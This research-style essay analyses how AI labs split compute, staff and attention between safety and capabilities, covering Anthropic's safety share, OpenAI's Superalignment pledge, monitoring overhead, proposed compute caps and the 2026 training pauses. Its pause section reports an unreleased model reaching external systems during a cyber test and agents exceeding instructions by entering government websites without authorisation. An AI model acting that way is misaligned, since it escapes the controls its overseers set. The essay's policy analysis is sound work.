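Estimates of how much of a lab's compute goes to R&D vary by company and year. In the estimates Gan collects, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 percent in 2025. Anthropic's own accounts show only that paying customers took at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude.

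OpenAI seems to have shifted a larger share of its compute to serving customers, while Anthropic shifted a larger share away from serving paying customers. When a company devotes more of its compute to customers and less to R&D, a safety team that gets 6 percent of R&D compute ends up with a smaller share of the company's total.

Spending is growing fast enough to outweigh such shifts. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost the company almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

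If 60 to 75 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to R&D, and the July week was typical, safety research used about $360 million to $450 million of compute in three months. That is roughly what the whole company spent on compute in 2023, and more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in the year-long periods in the table. But it is only about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute spending for the quarter.

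### More demand than chips

Anthropic's stock-market filing describes a single pool of compute and more demand than that pool can meet. This is the most direct evidence that uses of compute compete. It implies that when a safety experiment uses an hour of compute, another team or a customer usually wanted that hour.

In the filing, Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and says its strategy prioritises frontier research. Gan also argues that a company with unserved customers could sell more of its compute right away, so if it keeps that compute for research, it must value an hour of research above the money the hour would earn. Part of that value, Gan adds, lies in staying ahead of rivals. Anthropic could also sell the hours it uses for safety research, so it is giving up revenue to do that research, which is some evidence that it wants the results.

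Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so its managers may well have no figure for what a particular safety project displaced. It would therefore be going too far to infer that the company has compared the last hour of safety research with the last hour of capabilities research and found them equal.

The filing deserves more trust than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it. But it is also a sales document, and a company selling shares has a strong incentive to say that customers want more than it can supply. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offers about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for roughly a year and a half of compute at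 the third quarter's rate. Forlini adds that Anthropic's success depends on access to compute, and that the filing includes plans for the company's own data centres.

Labs can relieve a compute shortage by spending more money only while others have compute to sell or rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half, which left a lot for them to buy or rent from others. Epoch AI expects that the top labs could take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more closely on how many chips the world makes. Labs might then find it harder to prevent competition between safety and capabilities work by planning ahead, because they could no longer count on growing faster than the rest of the industry.

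This evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety researchers are short of compute. The filing describes demand across the whole company, and the 6 percent is what safety research used, which may differ greatly from what it could have used well.

A record of refused and delayed compute requests would be more informative, although it would miss people who had stopped asking. The best test would probably be to double a safety team's compute for three months and see how the team used it. If the extra chips sat idle, a lack of compute wasn't limiting the team's work.

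### The running cost of safeguards

Besides doing safety research, a lab has to run its safeguards every day, and these need more compute as the amount of work they protect grows.

In August 2026, during a partial pause in training, OpenAI introduced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. The percentage applies only to the monitored work, so if that work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add 5 percent to the company's total.

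The burden is heavier for the monitored teams. If a team has a fixed supply of 120 chips and the monitor needs 20, the team has 100 left for its own work, a sixth fewer than before. By Gan's square-root rule, that slows its research by about 9 percent, three times the slowdown from the entire share of compute that Anthropic spends on safety research.

But this assumes that the team could have done the work without a monitor. OpenAI had slowed some of its training until it could meet its own standards for alignment, security and monitoring. If the team can't train without a monitor, the 20 chips are needed to use the other 100, just as electricity is, and the monitor and the training are complements.

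Anthropic has published more about the scale of its monitoring, though not how much compute it uses. 凤凰网 reports that one Anthropic system checks what an AI agent is about to do and can block it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reads the records of finished work and marks around 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Monitoring on this scale would take a very large number of reviewers if people did it all, and the lab is using compute to avoid hiring them.

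The extra compute needed for safeguard classifiers can fall sharply. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers from a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers blocked most attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, but they added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues reported an overhead of about 1 percent. Most of the reduction comes from checking exchanges in two stages. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal signals as it runs, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier.

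According to Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers takes at most 27 percent of its compute spending. If the 2025 classifiers ran on all of that traffic, they would use up to about 5 percent of the company's compute, which is more than its safety research uses. The 2026 version would use about 0.3 percent, so nearly all the chips that the older classifiers needed could go back to serving customers.

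The reduction in the compute classifiers need came from research that itself used compute. A lab that cut its safety research in 2025 to save compute might have used more of it on safeguards in 2026. Safety research can therefore save at least as much compute as it uses, without making any model more capable. This applies only if the lab would have run the safeguard anyway, because a lab that would otherwise have run no classifier saves nothing when classifiers need less compute.

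The compute needed to monitor AI agents may not fall in the same way. A classifier that looks for instructions for making weapons has a fairly stable target, but a monitor has to follow an agent's actions over hours of work and judge whether it is covertly misbehaving, which gets harder as agents become more capable. The 20 percent and 1 percent figures come from different companies and describe different jobs.

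### What the companies keep back

Labs rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, according to Denain and Wu, whose best source has been stock-market filings. A separate figure for safety is even rarer. Only Anthropic's account gives one, since the estimates for OpenAI that Gan collects include safety research in the total for R&D. These figures are therefore not enough to tell whether 6 percent is high or low for the industry.

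Companies have an ordinary commercial reason for keeping quiet. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its assessment, and could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed breakdown of R&D compute would carry a similar risk, because it would tell competitors which kinds of experiment a leading lab considers worth the money. (This is less of an argument against publishing a single total for safety.)

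Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all its computing jobs. Each entry would list the job's chip-hours, chip type and kind of work, along with details such as the user, model and data. The public would see only the totals. They argue that a basic version wouldn't be robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

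In the invented example of a lab that isn't holding back, capabilities work takes 66 percent of all compute. A 6 percent error in measuring that share would be about four percentage points of total compute, which is roughly the share Anthropic spends on safety research. So an audit accurate enough to enforce a large cut in capabilities work could still fail to detect a lab moving all its safety research compute into capabilities.

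### Chips for outside researchers

Some safety researchers don't use a company's compute. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has offered researchers elsewhere the use of a cluster of 80 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Running day and night, the cluster would supply about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, worth about $1 million to $2 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the rate estimated above for the third quarter, Anthropic's safety research uses roughly a thousand times as much.

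Using such a cluster takes almost nothing from capabilities research. Eighty chips are too few to affect what the labs can buy, and a company can't take them back when a product is running late. Safety researchers do compete with each other for time on the cluster. A single project using all of it for a month would take nearly 58,000 GPU-hours and keep everyone else waiting.

Outside researchers can do a lot with this much compute, especially if they study small models or models that anyone can download. They can't train anything close to a frontier model with it. More chips also wouldn't let them look inside a company's private model, because that requires the company's permission and some of its employees' time.

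## Pledges and proposals to reserve compute for safety

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. People have argued ever since about how much compute OpenAI promised. The company set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and aimed to solve the problem within four years.

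OpenAI's plan needed a lot of compute. The company hoped to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount".

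### What 20 percent could mean

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered. A paraphrase can easily lose that limit. For example, the South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to mean a fifth of everything the company would obtain by 2027.

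The schedule was unclear even inside the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The choice matters a lot because OpenAI's compute was growing fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. The table shows the share of each year's compute that safety would receive if OpenAI had 100 units in the first year of the pledge and the total tripled every year.

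| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of current compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With 5 units a year, safety's share would fall from 5 percent to 0.2 percent without OpenAI breaking its promise. A fifth of current compute would come to 800 units over the four years, 40 times as much. (Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more computing per watt, so the real shares would probably shrink faster than the table suggests.)

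### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests, and one said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

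In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is less than either 20 units a year or 5. It would fit a schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded the team more than two years before that year began. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of chips, their age makes the shortfall worse. For example, if an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team whose old chips make up 2 percent of the total gets only about 0.7 percent of the computing.

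Five US senators asked in a letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to reserve 20 percent of its compute for safety and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would, so the question about the actual percentage no longer applied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reports. OpenAI also told the senators that it had always intended the pledge to cover the whole company, not just one team.

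OpenAI's account has some support in the 2023 announcement, which said the company expected "many teams" to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, so counting that existing work towards the 20 percent changes the promise. The account also doesn't explain why managers kept refusing chips to the team that OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem.

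Under the broader account, OpenAI would almost certainly keep the pledge. If the monitoring system that Constantin described covers a quarter of the company's compute, it uses about 135 of the 2,700 units in the table's fourth year. At that rate, it would use the pledged 20 units in under two months, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the pledge.

### Why safety research might need a reserve

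Companies rarely have to reserve chips for work their managers would fund anyway. The refused flex requests are the closest thing to a public record of what a safety team asked for and didn't get, and they suggest that managers repeatedly preferred to use the compute for something else. The team may have been competing with ChatGPT's customers rather than with capabilities research, since The Decoder reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, "firmly believes" the company could have grown faster with more compute.

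Company politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems then got worse, and sources also described Sutskever as the only team member with enough influence to get the team chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, part of the shortage came from a conflict that might not occur at another company.

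After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn describes this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Testing helps a company release its next model, so the company has a reason to give it chips. Research on systems that don't exist yet may produce benefits years later, and much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. A company that reviews its chip allocation every quarter could reject such research each time, even if the research would be worth the compute over four years.

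The need for a reserve is therefore evidence that one kind of safety work competes with capabilities work for compute in the short term. It is little help in estimating how much capability the company would lose by honouring the reserve, which depends on the reserve's size and on what the chips would otherwise be used for.

### Floors for safety and caps on capabilities

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for much more than OpenAI had promised. It called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, including work on problems such as interpretability, honesty and tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

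A third of a budget is a bigger demand than a third of compute, because a budget also pays for people. Suppose a lab devotes 6 percent of its R&D compute to safety, as Anthropic did in July 2026, and the rest to capabilities. Raising safety's share to a third cuts the capabilities share from 94 percent to about 67 percent. By the Greenblatt formula used earlier, that slows software progress by about 14 percent. If the lab also moves researchers in the same proportion, the slowdown is about 29 percent.

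A more recent proposal ties its deadline to AI capabilities. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd takes the 25 percent figure from nuclear power, saying that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The comparison is loose because a reactor's containment building and emergency cooling are more like a lab's classifiers and monitors than its safety research. ptd considers 25 percent obviously too little but thinks it could set a useful precedent.

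The AI Futures Project has made two proposals that would leave much less compute for capabilities. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested legal minimums, for example 70 percent of compute for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety. That would leave a company 5 percent for everything else. The government would adjust the minimums as it measured how fast capabilities were advancing.

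In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a cap on capabilities research instead of a minimum for safety. Each company would regularly publish a breakdown of its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check it. The company would then shift compute away from capabilities R&D. The percentages below are their illustration of such a breakdown, not data from any company.

| Use of compute | Illustration without a cap | Illustration with compute reallocated |
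|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| R&D with minimal effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The middle column adds up to 98. The missing 2 percent appears to be customer traffic that the company later trains on, which would explain why capabilities work takes 66 percent in total.)

In this illustration, most of the compute that leaves capabilities research goes to customers. But because total R&D compute shrinks, the share of it used for work with minimal effect on capability rises from about 6 percent to about 37 percent. That is slightly above the third that Bengio and colleagues wanted, at least in compute, even though the illustration sets no minimum for safety.

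Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use the year to prepare stronger measures. A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a lab's compute triples every year and it cuts capabilities work from 66 percent of its compute to 15 percent, it will be back to its original amount of capabilities compute after about 16 months, while still obeying the cap. Capabilities compute can keep growing under a percentage cap, whereas OpenAI's pledge was for a fixed amount, which shrank as a share of its total compute.

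Other proposals differ on when to act and what to restrict. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would wait until automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, then encourage companies to move compute and talent into wider use of AI or into safety and resilience. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers to stop companies from using their newest models internally. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as delaying internal use, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A delay alone would slow capabilities research but give safety researchers no extra chips.

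### Meeting a quota by relabelling

A company could meet a 25 percent safety quota by relabeling work it already does. In Dean and Larsen's illustration without a cap, 4 percent of compute goes to research with minimal effect on capability, and 64 percent goes to capabilities R&D. Suppose 21 of those 64 percentage points are dual-use work, such as training reward models or training agents not to cheat. If the company relabeled all of this as safety work, it would report 25 percent.

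A company could also give safety researchers its worst chips. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100, so that old hardware counts for less. This conversion wouldn't help a team whose jobs keep getting interrupted, or one whose chips are split into small groups that can't train a large model together.

A cap on capabilities work also tempts companies to label other work as safety, which is why the November proposals count dual-use work as capabilities. Dean and Larsen would also have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute used by projects classified this way really goes to capabilities work, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent does, the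 chance falls to about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description. Lifland points out that a company can also cheat by using compute that the auditors don't know about, which no sample of declared projects would reveal.

Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid having to define safety. Under their 25 percent minimum, a company would have to publish all the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check only that it had published them. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety work would therefore be sharing any advances with its competitors. But the blogger Daniel Tan suspects that labs have alignment research they can never publish because it reveals too much about how they train their models. That research wouldn't count towards the minimum and would have to fit into the remaining 5 percent. A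 company could also comply fully by running pointless experiments and publishing the results.

Westover and Sheffield suggest that regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety work if auditors can't apply it reliably. At a lab that had reached its cap, all safety experiments would then compete one for one with capabilities research, as dual-use work already would.

### How much compute safety research could use

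The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it. A fifth of OpenAI's 0.2 gigawatts is 40 megawatts. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 40 megawatts would power roughly 27,000 chips, or more than 1,000 per person. One or 2 percent of OpenAI's compute would give each person 50 to 100 chips, which is generous compared with the 80 that outside researchers share at the Center for AI Safety. The team still wanted more, which suggests that safety research could have used more than 1 or 2 percent, but doesn't show that it could have used 20 percent well.

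A small group can use thousands of chips if it trains large models or runs many AI research agents. OpenAI's 2023 plan included both, but the agents weren't yet good enough. They are much better now, so a group of 25 people that might have struggled to use its reserved compute in 2023 would find it easier today.

Using reserved compute well is harder than reserving it. Bengio and colleagues warn that safety problems, unlike capabilities, won't yield to "simply using more computing power to train bigger models". That doesn't settle how much running more experiments would help. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two possible futures. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research still depends on new ideas, has few clear measures of success, and speeds up greatly only in 2032. In the other, AI solves major safety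 problems in 2030, while capabilities progress is held up by the need for massive increases in compute. A large reserve in 2030 would be very useful if safety research was already speeding up, but mostly premature if it still depended on new ideas.

A quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $2.5 billion, roughly six times what its safety research probably used. Under Gan's assumptions about safety learning, six times the compute produces only about 70 percent more learning. That could still be worth the money if the learning prevents a catastrophe. But some of the extra compute would probably go to experiments such as repeating a test with ten times as many prompts, which cuts the statistical uncertainty to about a third. The added precision is valuable for detecting a rare and dangerous behaviour, but wasted when the answer is already clear.

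Monitoring can use up compute much more easily than safety research can. If OpenAI monitored everything it ran at the 20 percent overhead reported for its riskiest work, monitors would use about 17 percent of its compute. The lab could therefore nearly meet a quota that counts monitoring without funding any new safety research.

A lab could give its safety researchers first claim on a quarter of its chips and let other teams use whatever the researchers don't request. That would waste little compute, and the record of requests would show how much the researchers could use. Managers could still keep most of the reserve for other teams by hiring very few safety researchers.

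## Leadership attention, testing time and the training pauses of 2026

Leadership attention is harder to measure than a company's chips, because nobody records how a chief executive divides the week between product launches and safety problems. The evidence has to be indirect, such as how long managers allow for testing, which teams they close, and what they stop doing when a safety problem becomes urgent.

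The best-known complaint came from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and posted that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that much more of the company's "bandwidth" should go to getting ready for the next generations of models. His team had sometimes been short of compute, but his complaint about bandwidth was broader, and more chips alone wouldn't have resolved it. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, without accepting that products were the reason the work was unfinished. Leike had just lost a long argument with the people he was criticising, so his account of their priorities deserves some caution.

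### Shorter tests and closed teams

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Members of the safety team said they felt pressure to hurry, and one said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners. A member of the group that tests for catastrophic risks said the group had completed its tests, but agreed that the schedule was too tight and said OpenAI was rethinking its process.

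Here the safety team and the product team were competing for time. More chips would have helped only a little, because people still had to read and interpret the results.

The Financial Times described a longer trend in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a much stronger model. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods. METR, an outside tester of o3, noted that it had relatively little time and that more effort would probably have gotten better performance from the model.

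OpenAI's reply is plausible for some tests. A test that puts 10,000 fixed questions to a model finishes sooner on more chips, so a company can make up some of the lost time with more compute. Extra compute helps less when a tester is exploring what a model can do, because each idea depends on the result of the last one. Eight testers working for a week won't necessarily find what one tester would have found in two months. A short testing window probably harms this exploratory work most, and it is also the work most likely to find a danger that nobody had thought of.

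Team closures are harder to interpret. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven people and had been set up in September 2024. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. It moved the members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Despite its name, the team mostly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so closing it took few people, if any, away from alignment experiments. Senior managers may have heard about alignment less regularly afterwards, but the reorganisation alone isn't enough to establish that. The end of the Superalignment team is better evidence that OpenAI gave alignment low priority, because managers had also been refusing that team's requests for compute.

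These stories overrepresent conflict, because people leak quarrels more often than meetings that went well. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions that involve both safety and a product deadline, and ten of them end in a quarrel. If employees tell reporters about one quarrel in five but only one smooth decision in 200, more than four-fifths of the resulting stories will be about conflict. But until Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, so some quarrels presumably never reached the press. The leaked cases show that testing time and launch dates do sometimes conflict, but not how often.

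### OpenAI's two pauses

The pauses of 2026 are less exposed to that bias because the companies announced them. They are also the closest thing available to a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition without a researcher arranging it. They aren't a very good one, because the incidents that led to the pauses also changed the companies' plans in other ways, and nobody can observe the same company in the same month without a pause.

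The first pause followed two warnings, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI had allowed some testers less than a week with o3, but its leaders evidently could make time for testing once they believed a model might be dangerous enough.

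Eleven days later OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause covered the company's largest planned run of this kind. Meanwhile OpenAI tightened its research systems' permissions, network access and sandboxes (closed environments meant to keep a model away from other computers). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes this as a shift of resources towards safety. The new monitoring system that takes about 20 percent extra compute dates from the same weeks.

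An unreleased model had reached external systems during one of OpenAI's internal cyber tests, so a safety test had created a danger. Running such tests safely requires a secure sandbox, as does training a model with the same abilities. The engineers who repaired the sandboxes were therefore helping both safety and capabilities work, even though the repair delayed the training run.

The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it lasted from 20 September to 1 October and stopped both the training and the evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI therefore gave up some safety testing as well as capabilities work for those eleven days. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont,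 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

Some staff spent part of the pause working out what those safeguards should be. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and other hazardous industries already use them. The people who designed the training run have much of the knowledge needed to write one. They could more easily spare time for this while the run was stopped. Once training resumes, every new safety case will take hours they could spend preparing the next run.

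The pause also made heavy demands on a few leaders. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI held back a finished model because its own researchers had raised concerns. The next day, Altman was due to open the company's annual conference for software developers, and Brockman was expected at a White House meeting on AI. Safety got a lot of attention that week, but most of it came after things had gone wrong.

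It is harder to establish how OpenAI used its training chips during the pause. Serving customers was an obvious alternative, because earlier in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan when demand for Astra strained its capacity. If engineers could switch the chips to that work, the pause may have cost OpenAI little revenue or even brought some in. But eleven days is a short time to convert a training cluster to serving customers and back, so some chips may have sat idle or run smaller experiments.

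Some of the burden on researchers will outlast the pause. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A researcher who wants to train an agent on the live web needs a substitute, perhaps a stored copy of some websites, which takes work to build and goes out of date. But if the alternative is another shutdown of all frontier training, the restriction may save capabilities researchers more time than it takes up.

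### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay began with an argument that Amodei (2026) made in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. If he is right, some safety work takes weeks or months however much money a company spends on it. Safety teams could then fall behind even if they got all the chips they asked for.

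Two months later Anthropic acted on this by delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. It said no incident had prompted the decision, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company was prepared to wait longer. Outsiders can't check whether everything else the run needed would have been ready in November.

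The reports give more detail about Anthropic's staff than about its chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and the moves were indefinite. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow from the teams that build its models.

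Moving the staff may slow capabilities progress more than delaying the run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and says the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their algorithms and data during the delay, and the January run can use whatever they have learned since November.

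The chips don't have to be idle either. Suppose the run needs a fifth of a lab's R&D compute for six weeks. If the lab starts the run six weeks late and uses those chips for capabilities experiments first, it has only changed the order of the two jobs. Capabilities research gets the same amount of compute over the twelve weeks and loses only the benefit of having the new model sooner. If safety researchers use the chips for the first six weeks instead, capabilities research loses a tenth of its compute over the twelve weeks. By the Greenblatt formula used earlier, it loses about four days of progress as a result.

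If 1,000 people build the lab's models and 140 of them move to safety, the same formula gives an 8 percent slowdown, or about four weeks of progress lost in a year. That is roughly ten times the estimate for the pretraining delay. The figure of 1,000 is a guess. The loss would be smaller if AI agents took over much of what the 140 people used to do. It could be larger because senior leaders are hard to replace and their former teams may make decisions more slowly.

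Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His description is compatible with Lifland's estimate. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, delaying its next model by six weeks could use up nearly half of that lead. The delay hardly changes when somebody develops a dangerous capability, because research continues at Anthropic and everywhere else. Anthropic therefore loses a lot relative to the extra time the world gets, and a rival that didn't pause would gain most of what Anthropic lost.

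Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is some evidence that shareholders didn't expect the delay to do much commercial damage, though share prices respond to many things and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

A company can choose which of its sacrifices to publicise, so the announced ones are a biased sample. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an earlier exchange on this subject between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Amodei's examples included strict biological safeguards and the delay of the company's Mythos model. Calvin pointed to compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding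 up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered that the deals and spending were ordinary business and that the policy needed flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision. Forced decisions are still costly, but they are weaker evidence of what the leaders would choose freely.

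### Fourteen days before using a new model

Anthropic also made a smaller commitment that might slow capabilities research more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

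In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table lists their figures beside Lifland's medians for earlier milestones. The waiting-period estimates assume that the waits continue throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
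|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
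| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

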